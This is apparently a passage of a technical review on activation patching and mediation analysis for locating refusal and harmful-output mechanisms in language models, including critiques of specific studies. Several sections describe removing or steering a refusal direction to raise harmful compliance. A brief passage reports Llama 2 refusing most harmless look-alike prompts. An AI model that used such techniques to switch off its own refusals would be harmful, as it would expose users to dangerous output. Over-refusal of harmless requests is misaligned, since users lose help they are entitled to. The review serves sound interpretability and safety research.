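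Many studies still compare unrelated collections of prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a refusal direction from 450 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 450 harmless ones in Alpaca, two standard datasets. Large collections cover many kinds of harm and don't depend on any one word. However, every systematic difference between the collections, including topic and phrasing, affects the average. The harmful prompts also have no individual baselines, so M(a′) is undefined until the analyst pairs the prompts.

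Adding noise to a prompt avoids the need to write a counterpart. The analyst runs the prompt normally, runs it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent some of its words, and then restores selected activations from the normal run into the noised run. If restoring a component brings back the refusal, that component carries enough information about the noised words to produce it. That information might concern danger, topic or grammar, because the noise damaged all three. The baseline is a partly unreadable request rather than a harmless one.

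### How much a confounded comparison can mislead

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to adjust a safety analysis for topic. They studied toxic text completions from two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language, so a component that is active whenever politics comes up can look responsible for toxicity. They sorted the prompts into three topic clusters, then used entropy balancing to weight the prompts so that topic no longer correlated with the rest of their content, while keeping the weights as even as possible. They then estimated the natural indirect effect through each MLP with and without the adjustment.

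With the adjustment, the curve of effects across MLPs became flatter, especially for Bloomz, and Fotouhi and colleagues concluded that toxicity was less localised than it had seemed. They gave no single figure for the change and left switching off the identified MLPs as a test for future work. The clusters were also coarse, with toxicity rates between 6.6% and 8.7% for Bloomz and between 4.8% and 5.9% for Phi-3-mini.

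Fotouhi and colleagues made their estimates from recorded runs rather than by patching. Their weighting formula requires that a given activation could have occurred under different prompts, but a model computes its activations deterministically from the prompt. Patching avoids this problem. They reduced it by compressing prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each. The experiment is better evidence that topic can affect where toxicity appears to be located than it is of the size of that effect.

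In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the same point with a confound of known strength. In their training data, 95% of the harmful prompts used an adversarial style, such as role-play or a hypothetical framing, and 95% of the harmless prompts were direct requests. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for harmfulness and used it to classify new prompts. On Gemma-2B, accuracy was 94.7% when the new prompts had the same link between style and harm, 69.3% when style and harm were unrelated, and 44.0% when the link was reversed. The direction therefore tracked both style and harm, since one that tracked only style would score 95%, 50% and 5%, and one that tracked only harm would score about the same each time. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy under the reversed link was 24.0% at one layer and 22.7% at another, so style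 had even more influence in that model.

They also changed the models' activations along these directions. On Gemma-2B, this made the opposite kind of opening (compliance for harmful prompts, refusal for harmless ones) much more likely than the original kind in all three test sets. A direction can therefore have a strong causal effect on refusal even when it largely reflects the style of the prompts that produced it.

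Karlekar and colleagues point out that a direction may also fail to transfer because a model represents the same concept differently in different contexts. Their method fits one direction shared by all contexts and an additional one for each context. In Gemma-2B the shared direction kept 81.5% accuracy under the reversed link, but in Qwen2.5-7B it reached only 44.5% and 51.5%. The method also needs a label for each context, so it can't correct for a confound that nobody has thought of.

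### Heads that detect harm and heads that write refusals

Careful pairing can also separate two stages of refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* uses 51 word pairs to look for attention heads that react to a harmful word and others that help write the refusal. To find the detection heads, the researchers measured how strongly each head attended from the last token of the prompt to the position where the two prompts differ. A head scores highly if it attends to "bomb" much more than to "model" in the same position.

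To find refusal heads, they let the model reply to both prompts, averaged the residual stream over each reply, and took the difference between the two averages as a refusal direction. A refusal head is an attention head whose output points strongly along that direction while the model writes a refusal. They selected MLP neurons in the same way and called them safety neurons.

These scores come from reading activations, so they can only identify candidates. The causal test swapped the detection heads' outputs between paired prompts and measured how much the refusal heads then wrote along the refusal direction. The swap had a substantial effect in both directions in every model except Llama 3, where it closed only 0.7% of the gap when neutral values went into the harmful run and 18.2% when harmful values went into the neutral run. Putting harmful values into the neutral run had the larger effect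 in all six models, so the interaction was negative and other parts of the network must have supplied some of the same signal on harmful prompts. Because the measured outcome was the refusal heads' activity, the test shows that the two groups of heads are connected but not how much the connection changes the reply.

The researchers repeated their selection on random subsets, each containing 80% of the 51 pairs. The resulting sets of refusal heads overlapped by 0.79 to 0.97 on average, depending on the model, where 1 means identical sets. The selection therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual pairs, but any flaw common to all 51 pairs would also be present in every subset.

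In Qwen3, the refusal heads' average signal was 0.976 on harmful prompts, 0.356 on harmless prompts designed to look harmful (look-alikes), and 0.259 on neutral prompts, so alarming vocabulary explains little of the signal on harmful prompts. The corresponding averages in Llama 2 were 0.235, 0.145 and 0.148. Yet in a separate test, Llama 2 refused 69.4% of 1,000 look-alikes. If the two samples of look-alikes are comparable, this signal doesn't explain Llama 2's mistaken refusals. To explain them, an analyst would need prompt pairs in which the model refuses the harmless prompt.

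### Scoring the reply

The log-odds of refusal at the first token can be computed from one run without random sampling, but they depend on which openings the analyst lists as refusal or compliance. A refusal that begins "Explosives are dangerous" may be on neither list. A refusal and a compliant reply can also share a first token. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found that some patches restored the "I'm" of "I'm sorry", but the model then continued with "happy". The paper therefore marks separately the patches that produced a complete refusal. If a model starts most replies with "I'm", its responses to harmful and harmless prompts can look alike at the first token and diverge at the next.

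Scoring several tokens reduces that problem. Karlekar and colleagues average the log-probability over a whole refusal or compliance opening. This average still can't detect a reply that apologises, warns the user and then gives the instructions. Foo and Lee found that similar shifts at the first token changed most refusals in one model and none in another, so an effect on the opening may not predict a change in the full reply.

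*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* avoids lists of openings by comparing the probabilities of every possible next token. For two distributions P and Q, the distance is

distance = Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

summed over all tokens w. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no token in common. The outcome of a run is its distance from the harmless run, so the total effect is the ordinary distance between the harmful and harmless runs. A component's total indirect effect is the amount by which the distance shrinks when the harmful run receives the component's harmless value.

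This distance responds to any change in wording. Moving 30% of the probability from "Sure" to "Certainly" counts as much as moving 30% from "Sorry" to "Sure". It also doesn't distinguish refusal from compliance. The paper interprets a positive effect as a contribution to harmful output, but a component that causes refusal can also have a positive effect. If the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, removing that component's contribution makes the two runs more alike. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to look at which tokens gained probability.

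Judging complete replies comes closest to what matters for safety. StrongREJECT, a rubric applied by a second language model, records whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

A flat refusal scores 0, full compliance scores 1, and a reply that begins with disclaimers and then partly complies scores about 0.5. The rubric counts a reply with no useful specifics as a refusal, so a model that produces nonsense after an intervention can score the same as one that refuses. *From Detection to Refusal* uses a different judge, Llama Guard, which labels replies as safe or harmful and would probably label nonsense as safe.

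Judging complete replies is also insensitive to large changes in a model that is very likely to refuse. If an intervention lowers the chance of refusal from 99.9% to 95%, the log-odds of refusal fall by about 4, but only about one reply in twenty changes. It therefore makes sense to use the log-odds to find important components, then test those components on complete replies.

### Effects that add on one scale and not on another

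The choice of outcome also determines how much interaction the analyst finds. The two invented cases below differ only in their starting log-odds of refusal. In both, changing either the prompt or the component alone adds 3 to the log-odds, and changing both adds 6.

| | Start at −6 | Start at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a′) | −6 (0.2%) | −1 (26.9%) |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | −3 (4.7%) | 2 (88.1%) |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | −3 (4.7%) | 2 (88.1%) |
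| Y(a) | 0 (50.0%) | 5 (99.3%) |
| Interaction in log-odds | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction in probability | +40.8 points | −49.9 points |

The component adds three units to the log-odds in both cases. But when the effect is measured in probability, the component and the rest of the model seem to depend on each other in the first case and to duplicate each other in the second, because three units of log-odds change the probability very little near 0% or 100% and a lot in between.

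Effects can also add exactly in probability but not in log-odds. If the probabilities in the four runs are 1%, 31%, 31% and 61%, the interaction is zero in probability but about −2.5 in log-odds. An interaction of zero on one scale is therefore weak evidence that two parts of a model work independently. Some patterns do not depend on the scale. For example, if neither change has any effect alone and the two together raise refusal, the interaction is positive on every scale that rises with the chance of refusal.

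Log-odds are usually better for studying the mechanism, because they still show changes when the model is almost certain to refuse. Probabilities are better for describing what users will see. A paper that reports all four outcomes for each pair lets readers calculate both. Averages aren't enough, because the average probability can't be calculated from the average log-odds.

### Text the model has already written

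A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text written so far is also a mediator. Suppose an analyst removes a head's contribution but keeps the words "I'm sorry, but I can't" from the original reply. The next words will almost certainly continue the refusal, and the head will appear to have no effect. If the model instead writes its own reply from the start, the same intervention might change the first word and everything after it.

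Let T be the generated text. With the component set to its baseline value, the analyst can compare two outcomes on the harmful prompt:

original text kept: Y(a, M(a′), T(a))

new text written: Y(a, M(a′), T(a, M(a′)))

Subtracting the outcome with the original text from Y(a) gives the part of the component's effect that does not pass through the text. Subtracting the outcome with the new text from Y(a) gives the component's total effect, both through the text and outside it. The difference between these two effects is the part that depends on the model writing different text. Because models usually sample their text at random, each outcome should be an average over many samples.

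Fixed text is useful for scoring individual tokens, but the resulting effect may be weak evidence of whether the model would have refused. The refusal direction in *From Detection to Refusal* has the same problem. It comes from comparing activations during an apology with activations during a set of instructions, so some of the heads that align with it may be continuing a refusal that other components started.

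The problem is greatest in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before replying. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models on 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, generating five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain, and scoring the replies with StrongREJECT. Fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.212 to 0.108 in a distilled Llama model and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, and also reduced it in the other two models. If the models had settled on refusal or compliance before they began to reason, fixing the chain would have made little difference to this variation.

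Part of this reduction comes from the sample sizes. If a model complies at random one time in ten, whatever its reasoning, the standard deviation will average about 0.28 in groups of 25 replies but only about 0.17 in groups of five. Results for individual prompts are more convincing. On one prompt, the distilled Llama model's five chains scored 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and each chain's score was the same in all ten repetitions. Two runs on the same prompt differ only in their sampled text, so on that prompt the reasoning text determined whether the model complied.

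Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point at which the outcome is settled. They chose 32 prompts for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain; many other prompts led to refusal every time. They kept the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, and each time let the model write the rest. The distilled Llama model's outcome was often settled within the first few sentences, while GPT-OSS-20B's settled more gradually. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 repetitions. For a reasoning model, then, an analysis that stops at the last token of the prompt can miss where the outcome is decided.

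They also removed a refusal direction from the models' activations, which increased harmful compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in models that don't reason first. Because the models wrote new reasoning during these runs, the increase combines the removal's direct effect on the reply with its effect through the reasoning. Giving the altered models their original chains of thought would help separate the two effects.

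Written reasoning can also make up for missing components. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-26B on a visual puzzle in which it had to choose the picture that follows the same abstract pattern as two examples, and used patching to find the attention heads that supported this choice. When the three strongest heads were set to zero, the model's direct answers fell to chance, but it was still right 100% of the time when it reasoned step by step before answering.

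The heads therefore had a large effect on direct answers and no measurable effect on answers that followed reasoning. Refusal may behave differently, since describing a pattern in words may be easier than rebuilding a learned tendency to refuse. But the result suggests that a head identified using direct answers may not matter equally when the model can reason first.

### Measuring the total effect before looking inside

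Before patching, an analyst should calculate Y(a) − Y(a′) for every pair of prompts and read some of the replies. If the model responds to both prompts in the same way, there may be no effect to trace, or opposing effects along different paths may cancel out. If the first tokens match but the replies differ, the analyst needs a different outcome measure.

The average total effect is not enough, because total effects of opposite sign cancel, just as indirect effects do. The effect for a pair can be negative if the model refuses a harmless question that mentions bombs but answers a harmful one in polite, ordinary language. If such pairs balance the others, the average is zero even though the model responds strongly to every pair, and a head that carries half of the effect in each pair will rank at the bottom by average effect.

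The way an analyst codes the outcome can cause the same cancellation. Minegishi and colleagues showed each puzzle twice, with the matching picture once in position A and once in position B, to control for any general preference for one letter. A model that always chooses correctly favours A in one version and B in the other, so the average margin between the two letters can be zero. Measuring the margin in favour of the correct picture avoids this. For refusal, the equivalent precaution is to decide in advance which prompt in each pair is the treatment and to keep the sign of every effect.

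The analyst should report how many prompt pairs have positive, negligible and negative effects. Restricting the analysis to pairs with a large positive effect, much as Vig and colleagues did, is reasonable only if the question is how the model refuses when it does refuse.

The total effect is also a check on the patching code, because replacing the whole residual stream at any layer should reproduce the total effect. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, patches that supposedly replaced a complete layer had effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last, which doesn't fit a complete replacement. One possible cause is that the prompts had different lengths, so their positions didn't line up.

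## Carrying out the intervention

Each patched run reuses a value recorded in an ordinary run, so the ordinary run must come first. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) uses essentially the steps below to find which modules turn the numbers in a question into an answer, and the same steps work for refusal.

1. Align the two prompts. Split both into tokens and match each position in one prompt to a position in the other.
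2. Run the model on both prompts. Record the outcomes Y(a) and Y(a′) and the activations of every component under study.
3. Choose the component, the layer and the token positions to replace. A head's output at the last position is a different mediator from the same head's output at every position.
4. Run the model again on one of the prompts, and replace the chosen activation with its value from the other run. Copying M(a) into the harmless run leads to Y(a′, M(a)), and copying M(a′) into the harmful run leads to Y(a, M(a′)).
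5. Let the later computation proceed. Every later layer must recompute from the altered state. Holding later components at their recorded values as well would measure a narrower route.
6. Compute the total, direct and indirect effects and the interaction for this pair.
7. Repeat for the other pairs, then average each effect and report its spread.

The first step is easiest when both prompts have the same number of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues used only numbers up to 300, because the tokenizer splits larger ones. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a model that chooses among options with names and descriptions. It swaps the names, but only 86% of the name spans line up. An analyst can drop the pairs that don't match, but the findings then cover fewer kinds of request.

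Another solution is to map positions approximately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches the fixed headings in its prompt template and interpolates between them. This keeps every pair, but a patch may move a value from one word to a word with a different role. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) groups positions into those before, at and after the changed word so that it can average over templates of different lengths.

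A recorded value also depends on how every earlier layer processed the prompt, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If an analyst copies a head's output from the harmful run and finds a large effect, this shows that information passes through the head, but an earlier component may have produced it. They suggest starting with large parts of the model, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller ones. A full scan needs two patched runs per component for every pair, so large studies often use gradient approximations instead.

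### What each replacement value measures

Other ways to force a component's value are often easier to run than exact replacement, but most of them measure something different.

| Intervention | New value | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement | The component's value in the paired run | The natural or total indirect effect, depending on the direction of copying |
| Replacement along a direction | Only the coordinate along the direction comes from the paired run | The same effects, with that coordinate as the mediator |
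| Zero | Zero on every prompt | The effect of removing the component; on both prompts, the controlled direct effect at zero |
| Average | The mean over a set of prompts | The same quantities as for zero, but at the mean |
| Restoration after adding noise to the prompt | The component's value in the run without noise | The natural indirect effect, with the noised prompt as the baseline |
| Removal of a direction | Zero for the coordinate along the direction | The same quantities as for zero, for that coordinate |
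| Addition of a vector | The current value plus a chosen amount | The effect of a shift of that size |

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to explain the difference between zeroing and exact replacement. Zeroing a component can change the answer if the component carries information about the landmark, the language of the sentence or whether the sentence is about a location. Replacing the component's value with its value from "The Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark. Similarly, zeroing a head might disrupt refusal because the head tracks the language of the conversation, even if it carries no information about harm.

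An average keeps whatever the prompts in the set have in common, so the choice of set matters. If the component's output varies little among harmless prompts, its mean over them is close to M(a′), and the result approximates the total indirect effect. But if the set is half harmful and half harmless, the mean keeps half of the average difference between the two groups, and an analyst who uses it could underestimate the component's effect.

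Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model may still answer correctly if the noise is slightly weaker than researchers originally used. The total effect is then small, which leaves little for any component to restore. Analysts can also put random noise directly into a component, but the component then takes neither of its two natural values, so the result is not a natural effect.

Replacement along a direction changes one coordinate of an activation and keeps the rest. If v is a direction of length 1, h the current activation and h* the activation from the paired run, the new activation is

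h + (v·h* − v·h) v

where v·h is how far h extends along v. This estimates natural effects because the coordinate takes a value it had on the other prompt. Removing the direction sets the coordinate to zero instead, as in many tests of the refusal direction, but harmless prompts do not necessarily have a coordinate of zero.

Adding a vector to a component's activation is further from mediation analysis. A common choice of vector is the difference between the component's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Adding it to harmless runs gives the component the activation it would have on the paired harmful prompts on average, but rarely for a particular pair. If the outcome responded linearly, and equally strongly in every pair, the average effect would equal the average natural indirect effect. Otherwise, the result shows that the vector can steer the model, which is weaker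 evidence about how much the component ordinarily contributes.

### Replacing the complete state

Replacing the whole residual stream can test the patching code because the answer, the total effect, is known in advance. A short derivation shows when this holds. Let S(a) be the residual stream at every token position after some layer, on input a. The remaining layers receive nothing else from the prompt, so the outcome is a fixed function G of this state, with Y(a) = G(S(a)) and Y(a′) = G(S(a′)). If the two prompts align, replacing the whole state gives

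Y(a′, S(a)) = G(S(a)) = Y(a)

Y(a, S(a′)) = G(S(a′)) = Y(a′)

The natural indirect effect and the total indirect effect are then both Y(a) − Y(a′), which is the total effect, so the natural direct effect and the interaction are zero. That the interaction is zero also follows from the bound Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove on it, since nothing bypasses the complete state.

Replacing the complete state at any one layer reproduces the total effect, so a scan across layers must produce a flat line at that value, apart from rounding error. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* calls patching at all positions uninformative for this reason, and patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. Patching at all positions is still useful as a test, because any departure from the flat line means there is a mistake.

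A second test copies an activation back into the run it came from. The output should not change, since Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a). If it changes, the code is reading the activation at one stage of the computation and inserting it at another.

The full-state test is exact for the first token of the reply. When the model generates the second token, the layers below the patch attend to stored values they computed from the original prompt, so the continuation can differ from the source run's unless the analyst replaces those values too.

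Replacing only some positions breaks the equality. Suppose an analyst copies the harmless state into the harmful run at the last position only, after an early layer. The position of the word "forge" keeps its original state, and attention heads in later layers can copy information from it to the last position, so the measured effect may be close to zero. If the analyst patches after a late layer instead, most of that information has already reached the last position, and the patch has a large effect. After the final layer, no more information can move between positions, so replacing the last position alone reproduces the harmless run's next-token probabilities.

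*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows this pattern in a model told not to use a particular word. The study replaced the state at one position with the state from a run without the instruction. Making this replacement at layers up to 17 changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. In cases where the model had obeyed, the replacement raised the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. A rise like this shows at which layers the information reaches the chosen position, but it is weak evidence that the late layers computed the instruction's meaning.

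*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the final layer to check its patching. Patching the position where the model gives its answer must recover the whole difference between two runs at the last block, and it recovered exactly 1.000 of it. Patching the same position one block earlier recovered between 97% and 99%.

The result to expect from a patch depends on which token positions differ between the two runs. In a model that reads from left to right, every position before the first changed token has the same state in both runs. If only the last token differs, replacing the state at that position replaces everything that differs at that layer, and replacing the state anywhere else does nothing. This matters for *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), which appends a correct or an incorrect one-word answer to the same question and patches between the two runs. The paper discards the results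 for one model because recovery was about 1 at every layer, including the first, and 1.38 on some questions. It accepts the results for two other models, and the effect in one of them was about 0 at every layer.

If the patch replaced the residual stream at the appended word, a recovery of 1 at every layer is correct, and the zeros need explaining. The value of 1.38 is wrong whichever position the patch replaced. Before discarding a result, an analyst should work out what a correct patch would give for those prompts.

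### A layer scan that fails the test

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises in late layers, mainly through MLPs. They tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including base models. They paired harmful prompts from AdvBench with harmless versions, which a language model wrote by changing a few keywords. For each pair, they copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful run, first for whole layers, then for attention and MLP modules, and then for small blocks of neurons.

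A component's score is how much the patch shrinks the L1 distance between the next-token distributions of the harmful and harmless runs. In the scan of whole layers, the middle layers scored near zero and the late layers scored positive, except for the last layer, which scored negative. Late MLPs also scored positive, peaking at about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most attention modules scored near zero, but the one in the first layer had a strongly negative score.

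The paper describes the layer intervention as replacing all hidden states at a layer. If so, the patched run should match the harmless run, and every layer should have the same score, equal to the full distance between the two original runs. Scores that are negative or vary between layers are inconsistent with this description.

The problem is clearer in a single pair of prompts, one about making a bomb and the other about making a book. On this pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22, 0.13 at layer 24 and −0.08 at layer 27, the last layer. After the patch, the most likely next word was "shelter" at layers 22 and 24 and "shell" at layer 27. These words follow "bomb" much more naturally than "book", so information from the harmful prompt probably remained after a patch that was supposed to remove it.

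Several mistakes could produce such results. If the code replaced only the last position, the middle layers could score near zero and the late ones higher, but the last layer would have to score the full distance. Unequal prompt lengths could explain a negative score at the last layer, because the code might copy a state from the middle of the harmless prompt to the end of the harmful one. Some of the published pairs may differ in length, such as one that changes "minority groups" to "all groups" along with several other words. But the bomb and book prompts are probably the same length, and that pair fails too.

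The results fit better if the code replaced only what each layer added to the residual stream. The sum of all earlier layers' outputs would then still come from the harmful prompt, which would explain the small effects in the middle layers and the words that continue "bomb". It would also fit the negative score at the last layer, since replacing the last MLP alone had a negative effect. If so, the scores are valid total indirect effects of each layer's own contribution, and only their description is wrong.

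The negative value at the last layer could also arise because some software returns the final layer's state after a normalisation step that rescales it. Inserting that state before the step would rescale it twice. Copying each run's activations back into the same run would detect this error, and replacing the complete state would distinguish most of the other errors.

Even with a correct patch, a positive score could come from a component that supports refusal, because the measure doesn't distinguish refusal from compliance. This risk applies here because Ganguli and Moraffah describe the harmful prompts as ones the model is meant to reject.

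In the bomb and book example, the model seems to have been continuing the sentence as ordinary text, rather than refusing or complying. Its most likely next token before the patch was "calor", probably the start of "calorimeter", since a bomb calorimeter is a laboratory instrument. Ganguli and Moraffah describe the change from "calor" to "shelter" as a "bypassing of safety guardrails", but neither word is a refusal or an instruction. Before interpreting the scores, an analyst would have to sort the pairs by whether the model refused, complied or just continued the prompt.

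The finding about late MLPs doesn't depend on the layer scan, because replacing one module leaves other routes open and the result isn't known in advance. But late MLPs may affect the next word in many tasks. Stolfo and colleagues found that middle-to-late MLPs had large effects at the last token when the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered arithmetic questions. They then compared questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. The effect fell sharply, which suggests that these MLPs carry the result. A similar control for harm would compare two harmless requests whose replies begin with different words. If late MLPs had equally large effects there, their scores would reflect word choice in general.

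The evidence about neurons is weaker still. Ganguli and Moraffah found a significant effect for whole modules but not for any small block of neurons. They infer from this that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but the results would be just as likely if the effect were spread thinly over thousands of neurons. The researchers also assume that the neighbouring neurons in each block have related functions.

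They also steered the three highest-scoring layers towards harmlessness, which improved the model's defence by about 4%. Without a comparison with the same steering at other layers, this doesn't show that the scan found the right ones. In another experiment, AdaSteer, an existing steering defence, reduced the average layer score from 0.0119 to 0.0007, which they interpret as resistance to internal changes. However, no score can exceed the distance between the two original runs, so the scores would also fall if AdaSteer made the replies to the two prompts more alike.

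### States the model never reaches

A complete replacement always puts the model in a state that a real prompt produces, but a partial one usually doesn't, even when every value in it comes from a real run. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always lie within a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the first prompt and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates can move an activation out of the region where natural activations lie, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

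They also measured the problem in real models. They compared natural activations with those produced by adding a mean difference, by reconstructing them with a sparse autoencoder, and by distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. All three methods produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differ from each other.

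This does not make the measured effect wrong, because Y(a, M(a′)) is by definition the outcome of a mixed state. The mixed state becomes a problem when an analyst uses the effect to explain what the model does on ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, for example because the next layer multiplies the changed direction by zero. They call it pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once active.

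One constructed example has two classes of input, A and B, and three later units. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. The network answers A if any unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to the internal state for one class B input changes the answer to A, which seems to confirm that the difference represents the class. But the change activates only the third unit, which no real class A input activates. Moving the altered state back into the region that real class A inputs occupy removes the effect. In an extension of the example, the same patch produces A in some contexts and a third answer in others, so a test in only one context would miss one of these results.

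### The dispute over patching along a direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how such a pathway could mislead a search for directions. In their smallest example, a network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, which comes from the third value. The first value is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

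Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that weights the first two values equally, raises their sum from 1 to 5. The added 4 is split equally between them, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would give the same output, but here the third value did not change. The output changed because the patch added half the difference between the runs' disconnected values to the dormant value, which affects the output.

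This can happen in MLPs because their hidden layers are larger than their outputs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 values and writes to a residual stream of 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues tested a task in which a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. This fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Replacing the whole MLP activation instead slightly strengthened the preference.

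In the residual stream after the same layer, patching along a trained direction removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. Patching still removed 127.5% when the direction excluded the part that the relevant attention heads cannot read. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that DAS can succeed there even if the MLP has learned nothing relevant. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier information at that position can bypass the patch, and then checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

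Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these directions reflect how the network represents information. They take the third value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and test it by removing the disconnected part. The patched output then reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject a genuine direction.

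However, their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, which weakens the patch. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the direction defines. If we rescale the direction to length 1, the output reaches 5. But the misleading direction also passes this version of the test, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The small network illustrates the mechanism well but is a poor test of whether the method can recognise it.

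Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are more persuasive. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream, and they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They also note that a patch can halve a very small preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that consistently shifts the preference by almost half may still matter.

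In a second set of experiments, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction does little more than return the other prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, which would guard against overfitting. The direction in the name task, however, had already worked on new names and sentence templates. The two groups agree that the residual stream, not this MLP, carries the order of the names.

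### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when DAS trains its directions. It penalizes patched activations that lie far from the average of natural activations with the combination of properties the patch is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

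The penalty reduces all departures from natural states, whether or not they matter, and Grant and colleagues note that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well distance from natural states warns of this problem. They gave four language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from the nearest natural activation identified these interventions worse than chance (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). Interventions that succeeded through an added pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

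Their alternative restricts each MLP neuron downstream of the patch to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This identified the false successes well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, with an AUROC of at least 0.82 in every model. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC in the three larger models was between 0.39 and 0.70. A version that also restricts combinations of neurons did better in some models, but not reliably.

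DAS was especially prone to the problem. In models that contained the more visible kind of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but that search deliberately excluded the genuine direction. A trained refusal direction therefore needs this check more than an exact replacement of a head's output does, although passing it would not rule out an unusual combination of ordinary values.

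## When components back each other up or depend on each other

An attention head can supply most of the signal for a refusal and still score near zero when an analyst removes its contribution, because another part of the model compensates. This happened in the constructed example where either route alone was enough. Researchers call this self-repair and have measured it in real language models, almost always on simple language tasks.

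### Self-repair in a Chinchilla model

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. Each of their 1,209 prompts called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. The outcome was the logit of the most likely next token, the score that the model turns into a probability.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the amount the layer's output adds directly to the logit. These amounts can be separated because the residual stream is a sum, provided that the analyst holds the last rescaling step fixed. The second was the drop in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers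 that rely on it.

To find the reason, they removed one attention layer and measured every later layer's direct contribution again. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token, but after the removal they lowered it less.

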